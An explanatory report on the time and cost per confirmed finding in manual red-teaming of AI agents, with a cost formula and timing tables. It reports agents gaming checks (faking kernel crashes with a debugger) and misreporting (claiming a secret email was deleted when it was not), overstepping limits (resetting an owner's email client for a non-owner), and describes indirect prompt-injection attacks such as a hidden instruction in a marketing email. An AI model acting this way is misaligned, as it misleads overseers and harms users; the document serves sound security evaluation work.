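# Time and cost per finding in manual red-teaming of AI agents

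## What counts as a trial, a finding and a cost

Manual red-teaming of an AI agent is security testing in which a person tries, one attempt at a time, to make an AI system with tools do something it should not. Developers test their own products this way, government institutes test models that other organisations built, and competition organisers pay members of the public to take part. All of them generally pay for testers' hours, model time, and an environment of accounts, files and machines for the agent to act in. The cost per finding is the total cost divided by the number of distinct failures that the testers confirm. Few organisers publish this figure or everything an outsider would need to derive it. The main difficulty is that papers differ in what they count as one attempt and as one failure.

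### Attacking an agent by hand

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a browser, a command line, an email account or a graphical desktop. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, stress that agents perform actions that a chat assistant would only describe. In one of their cases, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to delete a confidential email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion and with the researcher's approval, it reset its whole email client, which the owner then had to reinstall. In chat testing, where the model only exchanges messages with the tester, the worst outcome would have been bad advice about email.

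*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes manual red-teaming as people simulating an adversary by writing prompts and interacting with a system. In automated red-teaming, models or templates generate the attacks. Mixed methods use software to multiply attacks that people wrote. This makes hours per attack hard to interpret, because one afternoon of writing can lead to thousands of runs.

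A tester can attack an agent by two routes. In direct prompt injection, the tester plays the user and types the attack into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the tester plays an outsider who cannot talk to the agent but can leave text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page, in a file or in an email. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls the indirect kind agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to developers building agents that combine trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single model input.

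Suppose a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. The inbox contains a fake marketing email whose text includes an instruction to mark a certain deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the assistant does both, and the user reads a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition, hosted by the security company Gray Swan, that used this scenario. The organisers fixed everything except the body of the marketing email, which each participant wrote, tested on the assistant, and rewrote after seeing what it did.

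Papers differ in how they distinguish direct from indirect attacks. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) classes an attack inside a document that the user uploads as direct, even if a stranger wrote the document. By the definition above, it would be indirect. Anyone comparing success rates for "direct" attacks across papers needs to check how each paper defines the term.

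### From trial to finding

A trial is one attempt by a tester against one agent on one scenario, from the planted or typed attack to the agent's last action. The scenario is fixed and consists of the agent's task, its tools, the place where an attacker can write, and the harmful action that counts as failure. The trajectory is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results from the trial. A campaign is a limited period of testing with a set target, testers and budget.

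Some campaigns judge only the trials that participants submit. In the Gray Swan competition, a participant could run any number of trials, which Dziemian and colleagues call chats, and submit the ones that looked promising. After the organisers removed duplicates, the 8,648 successes were 3.2 per cent of the 271,588 chats but 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 submissions (percentages calculated from these totals). The published attack success rate uses chats. *Attack success rate* normally means breaks divided by trials, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier competition on the same platform, divides by user sessions.

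A break is a trial that meets the stated criteria for failure. The judge may be a program, a model or a person, and the same behavior can count as a break under some criteria and not others. In most scenarios of the 2026 competition, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's final reply on criteria that included concealment. An assistant that marked the deadline email as read and then told the user about the strange instruction would not have counted as broken there. It would have in CAISI's tests, where an agent fails if it completes the attacker's task, whatever it tells the user afterwards.

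A finding is a failure that somebody has reproduced, judged to be real and separated from duplicates. Each condition excludes some breaks.

Reproduction comes first because language models vary from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many did not work again, though at least half did for the Claude and GPT models. For hijacks of its agents, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time (OpenAI, 2026). An attack that fails at first can also succeed when repeated. When CAISI tried five attack tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent on a single attempt to 80 per cent.

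Judging whether a failure is real sometimes requires checking more than the agent's account. In the email case from *Agents of Chaos*, the agent reported that the secret was gone, but its owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there.

Duplicates are the biggest difficulty in counting findings. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, so two texts that differed by a comma counted as two. They also found a cluster of 63 successful attacks built on one template, in which the attacker tells the model that it is inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes in wording, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This universal attack could fairly be counted as 63 breaks, 21 broken scenarios or one finding. A developer who wants to fix the underlying weakness will probably count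 it as one finding, while an organiser who wants to show a productive campaign has a reason to count 63 breaks.

The confirmed failure then needs a write-up. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which presents a framework for testing agents, lists a title, evidence, risk type, severity, remediation and the conversation turns that establish each finding. The hours spent preparing this write-up should count toward the cost of the finding.

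### The cost identity

With the terms fixed, the cost per finding is

cost per finding = (S + n(t·w + r) + b·v·w) / F

- S is the cost of setting up the environment: writing scenarios, creating accounts, building websites or machines. It falls due before the first trial. A free test framework does not bring it to zero. CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces for agents.
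- n is the number of trials, including those that the testers never submitted.
- t is the tester-hours that one trial takes, from thinking up the attack to reading what the agent did.
- w is the cost of one tester-hour. In a prize competition there may be no wage, and the prize money takes the place of the whole product n·t·w.
- r is the model and machine cost of one trial.
- b is the number of breaks that somebody has to check.
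- v is the hours that one check takes, including reruns, removal of duplicates and the write-up.
- F is the number of distinct findings left at the end.

For simplicity, the formula uses the same hourly rate for checkers and testers, and has no separate term for the model cost of reruns. An organiser who reruns every break dozens of times should add one. The formula covers costs only up to the confirmed finding, so it excludes the cost of repairing the agent.

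In a hypothetical campaign, set-up costs $6,000 and testers cost $100 an hour. The testers run 200 half-hour trials, each using $2 of model time. They get 20 breaks, each of which takes an hour and a half to check, and 8 distinct findings remain.

- Trials: 200 × (0.5 × $100 + $2) = $10,400
- Checking: 20 × 1.5 × $100 = $3,000
- Total with set-up: $6,000 + $10,400 + $3,000 = $19,400
- Cost per finding: $19,400 / 8 = $2,425

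If the testers submitted 50 of the 200 trials, the same $19,400 comes to $97 per trial, $388 per submission and $970 per break. The total also depends on which costs are included. An organiser who left out set-up and checking, and divided by breaks, could report $520 per "finding" for the same work.

It helps to rewrite the identity in terms of rates. Let p be the share of trials that end in a break (b/n) and u the share of breaks that survive as distinct findings (F/b). Then

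cost per finding = S/F + (t·w + r)/(p·u) + v·w/u

In the invented campaign, p is 0.1, u is 0.4, and the three parts are $750, $1,300 and $375. The agent's resistance and the testers' skill both affect the cost through p, and strictness about duplicates affects it through u.

Published reports usually give only some of these terms. Unusually, Zhang and colleagues report both the hours their human red-teaming took (144 across seven experts) and its approximate cost (US$20,000). *Securing the AI Agent* measures cost by the total number of dialogues, which is close to n and leaves out labour. Shapira and colleagues report that twenty researchers found at least ten significant security breaches in two weeks, but they do not give the number of trials. They did not need to, because they set out to show that such failures exist, and one example is enough to show this.

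### Reading the figure

The identity can help a tester decide how many trials to buy. If trials were independent and each had the same chance p of a break, a tester would need about 3/p trials for a 95 per cent chance of at least one break. Success rates in the 2026 competition ranged from 0.5 per cent for the most resistant model to 8.5 per cent for the least, so a tester would need about 600 trials for the former and 34 for the latter. At the invented campaign's $52 a trial, those would cost roughly $31,000 and $1,800, before set-up and checking. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because testers learn from each failure and real trials are therefore not independent.

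The identity also helps a reader judge the size of a reported campaign, which depends on tester-hours (n·t) and trials (n) rather than calendar time. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. "Two weeks of red-teaming" could mean one person working occasionally or twenty people working full time.

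Taken alone, though, the cost per finding can mislead badly. In software engineering, where the problem is older, Jones (2012) argues in *Software Quality Metrics* that cost per defect penalises quality. In his example, every stage of testing costs $2,000 to prepare and run, and every repair costs $378.75. A stage that finds 50 defects costs $418.75 per defect, while a stage that finds only one costs $2,378.75. The testers are no less efficient in the second case, but there are fewer defects to find, so the fixed cost is spread over fewer of them.

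The effect is stronger for agents because most of the money is spent on trials that fail. If the developer in the invented campaign halved the agent's break rate and the testers ran the same 200 trials, they would get 10 breaks and 4 findings for $17,900. Each finding would cost $4,475, nearly twice as much as before, even though the agent is safer.

A high cost per finding, such as $4,475, can mean a robust agent or a weak campaign, and the figure alone isn't enough to determine which. On one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81 per cent of the time. These rates imply that the number of trials per success fell from about nine to little more than one, although the agent hadn't changed. This calculation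 leaves out the hours spent developing the new attacks.

The instructions given to testers may also affect how often their attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which they varied only the instructions. Success rates were higher when the instructions contained examples and lower when they spelled out definitions of harm. The attacker was a language model, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown, but the instruction templates came from exercises that real organisations had run with people.

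A sensible check is to give the same testers a second agent with known weaknesses. If they break that one at low cost and the new one only at high cost, a weak campaign is a less likely explanation for the high cost. Competitions include this comparison by design, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the models in the 2026 event differed sharply in how many successful attacks participants found.

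If a campaign has no findings, its cost per finding is undefined because F is zero. The organiser can still report the money spent and an upper limit on the break rate. If the trials are independent, 200 trials without a break are compatible with a true break rate of up to about 1.5 per cent.

Findings also vary in importance. CAISI's five attack tasks ranged from emailing an untrusted recipient a harmless message to copying out the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom, and success rates differed widely between tasks. Testers under pressure to lower the average cost can do so by collecting trivial failures. Counting only serious findings in F removes that incentive, but it makes F smaller and noisier. If 2 of the 8 findings in the invented campaign were serious, the cost per serious finding would be $9,700.

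## How long one trial takes, from preparation to a confirmed result

The cost identity charges a campaign for t, the tester-hours in one trial. That figure can differ a lot from the time on the clock. An agent may need twenty minutes to finish its task. If the tester watches the screen, those minutes cost twenty minutes of wages, but they cost almost nothing if the tester spends them writing the next attack. Let a be the minutes of work that a trial demands from the tester in any case, m the minutes that the agent runs, and f the share of the run in which the tester can do nothing else. Then

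elapsed minutes = a + m

tester-minutes = a + f·m

A trial with 12 minutes of work and a 20-minute run takes 32 minutes from start to finish, but takes up between 12 and 32 minutes of the tester's time.

Published timings mostly cover running the agent and reading its log. Estimates for the other steps seem to rest largely on judgement.

### The steps of a trial

The tester first chooses a scenario, which takes a minute or two with a fixed list. In an open-ended test, the tester has to learn what the agent can access and think of a harm worth testing for. This can take hours, but the same work usually covers many trials. Building the scenario is part of set-up and is counted separately.

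The time it takes to write the attack probably varies more than the time for any other step. For a first attack on an unfamiliar agent, the tester has to study its tools, work out what their output looks like, and write text that could pass as part of it. By the twentieth attempt, the tester may only change one sentence. Using software to write the attacks would make the exercise automated red-teaming, but the tester can write one while an earlier trial is still running. Planting the text takes seconds if the test interface has a box for it, but longer if the tester must send a real email or edit a live web page and then wait for the change to show up where the agent will look.

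The tester starts the agent by giving it the user's task, which is quick, and then waits or watches. Some agents ask the user for approval before making a purchase or sending a message, and a tester who plays the user has to answer. Each answer takes seconds, but the requests come at unpredictable times, so the tester can't give full attention to anything else, and the agent sits idle if the tester has walked away. The organiser also needs a rule for the answers, because a tester who approves everything will record more breaks than one who behaves like a wary customer. A script that approves every request frees the tester completely, but the trial then provides no evidence about whether a real user would have stopped the attack.

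Once the agent has finished, the tester reads what it did, resets the environment and records the result. A virtual machine can return to a saved snapshot unattended. Resetting real accounts takes longer because someone has to delete the sent messages, restore the files and clear whatever the agent stored in memory. If the tester skips the reset, the agent in the next trial may read material left over from the last attack. Logging software can record the attack text, the model version and the outcome, so the tester only needs to add a sentence or two on why the attack seems to have failed. This note is useful mainly for writing the next attack.

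### How long the agent runs

Agents that work through a graphical desktop can be very slow. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer jobs in a web browser, office programs and other applications. They report that a computer-use agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. On a task to create a user account with access to a single folder, Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, which works out to about 48 seconds a step. GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as long.

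Mouse clicks and typing accounted for less than 2 per cent of the time. Almost all the rest was spent on calls to large models, which planned each step and then either reviewed the last action or chose between several candidate actions. Each call included the history of all earlier steps, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones, and a task with twice as many steps takes more than twice as long.

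Agents also take more steps than they need. Abhyankar and colleagues studied 16 agents and found that even the leading ones took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. *UI-CUBE* (2025) reports that OpenAI's computer-use model took 1.6 times as many steps as people doing the same tasks, and Anthropic's took 2.7 times as many.

Some runs are much shorter. *OSExpert* (2026) reports average times of 240 to 361 seconds for OpenAI's computer-use-preview, depending on the group of tasks, but the agent completed almost none of them. All these measurements come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well be faster per step, but calling a large model before every click will still cause delay.

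For agents that work through text commands, the best timing data come from security research. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) built K-Repro, a system that receives a security patch for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and tries to write a program that triggers the bug in the unpatched version. They ran it on 100 real bugs with each of two models. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) had four agents search open-source programs for inputs that would crash them, giving each agent ten tasks and limiting each run to two hours.

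| Agent and model | Source | Average minutes per run | Average model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Repro, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, highest reasoning setting | Pu and colleagues | 19.3 | $4.02 |
| K-Repro, GPT-5.1 Codex, medium reasoning setting | Pu and colleagues | 33.8 | $4.66 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Lu and Chen | 11.6 (arithmetic) | $0.86 (arithmetic) |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Lu and Chen | 21.7 (arithmetic) | $2.14 (arithmetic) |
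| EnIGMA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Lu and Chen | 65.0 (arithmetic) | $2.11 (arithmetic) |
| Cybench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Lu and Chen | 80.8 (arithmetic) | $4.93 (arithmetic) |

In these runs, the agents worked unattended on difficult security tasks and nobody was attacking them, so none of the runs was a red-team trial. A red-team scenario such as the email assistant with the fake marketing message may need only a few tool calls. The figures are better evidence of how long a capable agent can keep working than of how long a typical trial lasts.

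One product's timings are a poor guide to another's. OpenCode and Cybench used the same model, yet Cybench took seven times as long and succeeded on half as many tasks. The software around the model can matter a great deal, because it determines what the model sees at each step and how much work it repeats.

Some runs also took much longer than average. With the medium setting, the longest failed run in the kernel study lasted 299.7 minutes, and the most expensive failed run cost $31.30. Nine out of ten successful runs finished within 39.2 minutes. Pu and colleagues calculate that a one-hour limit would have kept every success at the highest setting and lost only two at the medium one.

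A red-team campaign also needs a time limit, because one stuck agent can hold up a tester for an afternoon. But it should not simply copy the one-hour limit from the kernel study. A failed run in that study meant the agent could not do its job, whereas a failed red-teaming trial often means the agent ignored the attack and finished its ordinary task on time.

Model costs of $4 to $5 are small next to wages. At the invented campaign's rate of $100 an hour, that amount pays for two to three minutes of a tester's time, whereas having a tester watch a twenty-minute run costs $33. An organiser who wants cheaper trials should therefore look first at what testers do while they wait.

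Testers can spend less time waiting by running several trials at once. If each trial needs ten minutes of the tester's work and the agent then runs for twenty, three copies of the environment keep one tester fully occupied (1 + 20/10). But the tester then writes the second and third attacks before seeing the result of the first. This hardly matters when trying one known template on thirty scenarios, but it is a real loss when exploring an unfamiliar agent, because most of what the tester knows about it comes from watching attacks fail.

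### Starting from a prefilled transcript

Skipping most of the task saves even more time. In the 2026 Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues wrote the opening of each conversation in advance: the user's request, the agent's earlier messages and tool calls, and the tool results, with one gap for the attack. A participant filled the gap, and the model received the whole transcript as if it had already done the earlier work. It then acted for one turn, which could include several rounds of tool calls.

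If a poisoned web page appears at step 40 of a 50-step desktop task, starting the test there would save an estimated 32 minutes of a 40-minute run at Agent S2's average pace. The true saving would be smaller because later steps are slower, as the model has to process at least forty steps of history before each action. Even so, the tester would get the result in a fraction of the time and could try again while the idea is fresh.

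Resetting is also trivial when the tool results are text. In the competition's tool-use scenarios, either a language model simulated the tools or the organisers supplied fixed responses, so there was no real inbox to restore after a trial. Every participant started from the same point, which makes the results easier to compare.

The method leaves out several things that matter in a deployed agent, most basically whether the agent would have opened the poisoned page at all. A tester also can't win the agent's trust over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study attacks in which the attacker adapts to the agent's responses. The earlier competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* allowed conversations of several turns, and one published example shows a user persuading a medical assistant to open another patient's records. Each extra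 turn takes more time because the tester has to write another message and wait for a response.

A trial that ends after one turn would also miss attacks that rely on the agent's memory, such as a false note that the agent stores on Monday and acts on the following week. It would not show later consequences either. With simulated tools, nobody can check the agent's claims against a real mailbox, as the owner did in *Agents of Chaos*.

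Prefilled trials are too favourable to the attacker because participants could read the whole opening and knew the exact action they had to cause, which a real attacker would have to guess or find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. It is probably sensible to search for attacks on prefilled transcripts and then repeat the successful ones on a live agent, so that the slower live trials are needed only for attacks that have already worked once.

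### Confirming a break

A program can often determine almost immediately whether the harmful action took place by searching the agent's tool calls for the one that the scenario forbids, with the right arguments. In the 2026 competition, 32 of the 41 scenarios used both a program and a model judge, 7 used only a program and 2 used only a model judge. The model judge scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and every score had to exceed 7. Dziemian and colleagues based that threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

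A checking program can wrongly record a success when an agent meets its criteria in an unexpected way. In the kernel study, a crash counted as success, and in four cases the agent produced a fake crash by using a debugger to alter the kernel's memory or call its functions directly. Pu and colleagues inspected every success at the highest setting by hand, classed the fakes as failures, and then added rules to their program to catch them. A red-team organiser should expect people to check the first breaks in each scenario closely and rely more on the program later.

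Language-model judges are less dependable. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests agents for unsafe behaviour, had pairs of people label 160 trajectories as safe or unsafe. The two people agreed on 80 per cent of the trajectories, and the model judge gave the same label in 85.2 per cent of those cases.

When breaks are rare, a model that judges trials with 85 per cent accuracy can flag more false alarms than real breaks. Suppose that 200 trials contain 20 real breaks, and that the model is right 85 per cent of the time about breaks and non-breaks alike. It will flag 17 of the real breaks and 27 of the 180 other trials. People then have to check 44 trials instead of 20, and more than half of those are false alarms. If a program first confirms that the harmful action happened, most of the false alarms should disappear, and the model only has to judge what the agent told the user.

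People still have to judge some cases. In the 2025 competition, automated systems gave the first verdict and experts from the UK AI Security Institute reviewed appeals. This limits human review to disputed cases, but participants have no reason to appeal when the automated judge wrongly counts their attack as a success, so organisers also need to check a sample of the successes.

The next step is to check whether the break was a fluke. Dziemian and colleagues judged each attack in the competition only once, and many of the 2,679 successes they later reran failed on the model they had originally broken. Reruns against the Claude and GPT families succeeded at least 50 per cent of the time, about the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL, which were much easier to break initially. So even for models with these higher rates, a campaign that counted every first success as reproducible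 could overstate its findings by up to a factor of two.

The kernel study had similar results for long runs. When Pu and colleagues repeated all 100 cases at the highest setting, successes fell only from 56 to 52. But 11 cases succeeded only the first time and 7 only the second, so the outcome changed in 18 cases. A finding is an individual result, so it may not repeat even when the total is stable.

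The number of reruns needed depends on what they have to show. A few are usually enough to show that an attack can work again. If it succeeds half the time, three reruns give an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one success. Showing that it works at least half the time, as OpenAI's bounty requires for hijacks, takes more. With ten independent reruns and a pass mark of five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 70 per cent passes in 95 per cent of cases, but one with a true rate of 30 per cent still passes in 15 per cent.

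Ten reruns of a prefilled trial need only a script and time to run. Ten runs as long as the average K-Repro case would take more than three hours of machine time and about $40 (arithmetic), and would still not need a tester. The labour cost rises sharply only when somebody has to answer confirmation requests or restore real accounts after every rerun.

### Reading the log

Researchers have timed people reading agent trajectories, though to find ordinary errors rather than successful attacks. The shortest times come from *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), in which reviewers spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each trajectory from agents that handle industrial equipment data. The reviewers assessed each one themselves before looking at a model's verdict.

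*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports review times of about 20 minutes for customer-service agents and 30 minutes for data-science coding agents. The reviewers had more than ten years' experience, and a model had already marked the suspicious steps, so they only had to judge whether the model was right.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to find the decisive mistake in each of 184 failures of multi-agent systems. The experts spent 84.3 hours in total, including discussion and cross-checking, which works out to about 27 minutes per failure. The task was difficult partly because the log did not always contain the answer. If an agent had looked for something on a website, the expert might have to visit the site to see whether the information was there.

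Software engineering tasks take longest. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used four annotators with debugging experience to label errors in 148 trajectories. Pisupati and colleagues put the time at about two hours for each trajectory from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs.

People stop reading trajectories in full once they get long enough. The failed search-agent trajectories in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. The annotators had a model propose likely errors, then checked each proposal against the trajectory. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a similar procedure for 1,794 coding runs averaging about 35 steps (calculated), because fully manual annotation would have been too expensive.

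Pre-screening saves time but misses some errors. In *Beyond Final Answers*, the model judge agreed with people about whether there was an error in 78.6 per cent of trajectories. In trajectories where both found an error, the judge missed 15 of the 19 logical errors that people identified, such as conclusions that contradicted earlier reasoning.

Most red-team trials don't need this kind of reading. The tester knows what text they planted and which action they wanted, so they can usually tell from a quick look at the tool calls whether the attack worked. A full reading makes sense for a break that may become a finding, because somebody has to explain what went wrong. Reserving full readings for these cases moves much of the reading time from t to v, which applies only to breaks. However, testers who look only for the planned action will miss harms that nobody planned. Reading a sample of the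 "failed" trials in full would catch some of them.

People often disagree about where a failure began. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students traced failures in long trajectories to their root cause. When two of them read the same trajectory, they chose the same step in only 40.3 per cent of pairs, and in 38.1 per cent their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Red-teamers have an easier job because they know where the attack entered. But if a write-up names the exact step where the agent went wrong, a second person should probably check it.

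### Tester-hours per trial

The estimates below give the tester's time, in minutes, for three kinds of trial. In the low case, the tester makes a small change to an existing attack on a prefilled transcript. In the middle case, the tester tries a new variation against a live agent that runs for twenty minutes, and does other work for most of that time. In the high case, the tester writes a new attack, watches a graphical agent for forty minutes, and reads the whole log.

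| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the scenario | 0 | 2 | 5 | Assumed |
| Write and plant the attack | 2 | 10 | 45 | Assumed |
| Start the agent | 0 | 1 | 2 | Assumed |
| Wait or watch | 1 | 5 | 40 | Low: assumed. Middle and high: run length measured on other tasks, tester's share assumed |
| Answer confirmation requests | 0 | 1 | 5 | Assumed |
| Read the trajectory | 1 | 10 | 30 | Low: assumed. Middle and high: measured on other tasks |
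| Reset the environment | 0 | 1 | 10 | Assumed |
| Record the result | 1 | 2 | 10 | Assumed |
| **Total minutes** | **5** | **32** | **147** | Arithmetic |
| **Tester-hours** | **0.08** | **0.53** | **2.45** | Arithmetic |

The middle trial takes 47 minutes of elapsed time, but the tester is free for 15 of those minutes while the agent runs. In the other two trials, elapsed time and tester time are the same.

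Confirming a break comes on top:

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and supervise reruns | 2 | 10 | 60 | Assumed |
| Read the log closely enough to explain the failure | 10 | 30 | 120 | Measured on other tasks |
| Get a second opinion or settle an appeal | 0 | 10 | 30 | Assumed |
| Remove duplicates and write up | 5 | 40 | 120 | Assumed |
| **Total minutes** | **17** | **90** | **330** | Arithmetic |
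| **Tester-hours** | **0.28** | **1.5** | **5.5** | Arithmetic |

The middle totals are close to the invented campaign's half hour per trial and hour and a half per check. The agreement is weak support for either set of numbers, since most of the minutes are assumptions. The time to write an attack is the least certain item and, in the high case, the largest. An organiser could replace that guess by timing the first dozen trials.

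If one trial in ten ends in a break, confirming the breaks raises the average time per trial to about 7 minutes in the low case, 41 minutes in the middle case and 3 hours in the high case (calculated). At the 2026 competition's rate of 3.2 breaks per 100 chats, the middle-case average would be 35 minutes. When an agent seldom breaks, shortening the ordinary trial therefore saves more time than speeding up confirmation.

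## What the test environment costs to build, reset and isolate

An organiser pays for most of the environment before the first trial, so this spending is part of S in the cost identity. Resetting the environment after a trial that changes something adds to the tester-hours (t) if a person does it, or to the machine cost (r) if a program does. Throughout the campaign, somebody also has to make sure that the agent can't do real damage outside the test. The costs of building, resetting and isolating the environment all tend to rise as it becomes more realistic.

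### Four kinds of environment

The cheapest environments consist of text, so building them is mostly writing. The 2026 Gray Swan competition had 18 tool-use scenarios in areas such as shopping, healthcare, finance and home automation. The tool results were prewritten or generated by a model, with no working shop or clinic behind them. Dziemian and colleagues left a slot for the attack in a field that would normally contain a stranger's words, such as a message or a review.

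A result written in advance costs almost nothing to serve, but it only covers the tool calls its writer expected. A model can answer any call, but it may contradict its earlier answers, and each answer takes time. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) analysed logs from tau2-bench, a test in which a language model plays the user, and found that interaction with the environment took about 41 per cent of the evaluation time.

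For the 15 coding scenarios, the organisers based the prefilled conversations on transcripts from real coding tools. They also cloned open-source software projects, which gave the agent a large body of real code that nobody had to write for the test. They still had to find places where an attacker could plausibly leave text, such as a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change.

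The 8 computer-use scenarios needed small websites, such as booking systems and content moderation dashboards, with the attack in a sidebar or an advertisement. An agent that works from screenshots needs realistic-looking pages and working buttons. The builder can leave out every page the scenario doesn't use, so these sites are far simpler than the ones they imitate.

Building websites for the test environment can also become a large project. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks that relies on 31 self-hosted websites, including stand-ins for email, banking and team chat. Many tasks require the agent to combine information from several sites, so the builders had to keep names, dates, amounts and message histories consistent across all of them. They wrote a shared template for saving, editing and resetting a site's contents, which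 should make each additional site less work to build than the first.

Some organisers can reuse an existing environment instead of building one. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with open-source programs that anyone can host, such as GitLab for code and RocketChat for messages. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a framework for attacking computer-use agents, reused two of that project's sites and a forum from an older benchmark, but still needed scripts to insert attacks into each site. Reuse reduces the work but rarely removes it, as CAISI's repairs to AgentDojo also show.

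The most realistic environment is a live machine with real accounts. Shapira and colleagues gave each of their six agents a virtual machine at a cloud provider, with 20 GB of storage, and kept it running day and night. A dashboard program made the machines easier to create, but configuring the agents was much harder. The researchers had to install software by hand for the browser tool and email. When they couldn't solve a problem by talking to the agent, they ran a separate coding assistant on its machine, which usually worked better.

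Email was the hardest part to set up. The researchers first spent considerable time giving one agent access to a browser, hoping it could open an account alone. It could not, so they helped it register with Proton Mail, but its browser tool was incompatible with the provider's website. They switched to command-line mail programs, many of which expected a person to answer prompts, and worked through the problems with a coding assistant's help. The agent's first email arrived the following day.

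Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and for the first few days some agents had no working scheduler. Someone had to notice the failure and restart the job, or tell the agent to check its email. The researchers upgraded the agent software during the study, on 10 February, which fixed part of the problem.

Faults like these can distort a red-team result. If an attack sits in a mailbox and the scheduled check never runs, the trial looks like a successful defence. An upgrade mid-campaign means earlier and later trials tested different systems, so the organiser should either freeze the version to get a single break rate or report the two periods separately.

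A live environment also needs believable contents. For one test, Shapira and colleagues invented an owner with an address, bank details and private correspondence. They asked the agent to send some of the emails to fill his mailbox, but it declined to send certain details, such as a social security number, so they sent those by hand.

Assuming each agent takes two working days to set up, six agents would need 96 hours. At the invented campaign's rate of $100 an hour, setup would cost $9,600 before anyone attempts an attack.

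### Person-hours per scenario

The best published figures for building agent environments come from benchmarks that measure how well agents do ordinary work. *OSWorld* (2024), the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, reports about 1,800 hours of work by nine computer science students. Xu and colleagues report about 3,000 hours by 20 students, software engineers and project managers. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, again at $100 an hour.

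| Benchmark | Tasks | Person-hours | Hours per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, one application, before checking | 268 | 650 | 2.4 | $243 |
| OSWorld, several applications, before checking | 101 | 750 | 7.4 | $743 |
| OSWorld, all tasks, with checking | 369 | 1,800 | 4.9 | $488 |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 3,000 | 17.1 | $1,714 |

In OSWorld, tasks that involved several applications took three times as long to create as tasks in a single application. On average, students spent about one hour preparing a task's starting state and two hours writing and testing the program that checks the result. The itemised hours cover only the tasks and their checks, so writing the software that runs the virtual machines probably took additional time.

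Xu and colleagues write that some of the more complex tasks in TheAgentCompany took over ten hours each, which suggests that most took less. An average of 17 hours per task is hard to reconcile with that unless the total includes shared work, such as reviewing code and filling the company's sites with data. The average probably covers the time spent on each task plus a share of the work on the common environment.

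Benchmark tasks are only a proxy for red-team scenarios. A benchmark has to recognise every acceptable way of doing a job, and OSWorld 2.0 uses an average of 27 checkpoints per task to do so. A red-team scenario may only need to detect one forbidden action, so its checking program can be much shorter, but its builder has to choose a harm that fits the agent's task and a place where an outsider could write. Even the 2.4 hours for a single-application OSWorld task may be too high an estimate for a text-only scenario, while 17 hours could easily be too low for a live machine with real accounts.

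Somebody also has to try out each scenario before the testers get it. Yuan and colleagues had two people complete each task from start to finish, neither of whom had written it. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, so two run-throughs would take roughly 3.2 hours per task, or 350 hours for the whole benchmark, if the median is treated as an average.

A red-team organiser also needs to try the scenarios with the agent. In early experiments for *RedTeamCUA*, GPT-4o often failed to find the page that contained the attack, which made it look more secure than it was. *RedTeamCUA* added a mode that places the agent directly on that page, and checked that every agent could finish the ordinary tasks when there was no attack.

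Combining user tasks with attacker goals can produce many scenarios from little work. *RedTeamCUA* pairs 9 user tasks with 24 attacker goals, which gives 216 combinations. Each combination has two versions of the user's request (vague and detailed) and two of the attack (plain language and code), for a total of 864 tests. In a manual campaign, the testers write the attacks themselves, so the two prewritten attack versions aren't needed and 432 scenarios remain.

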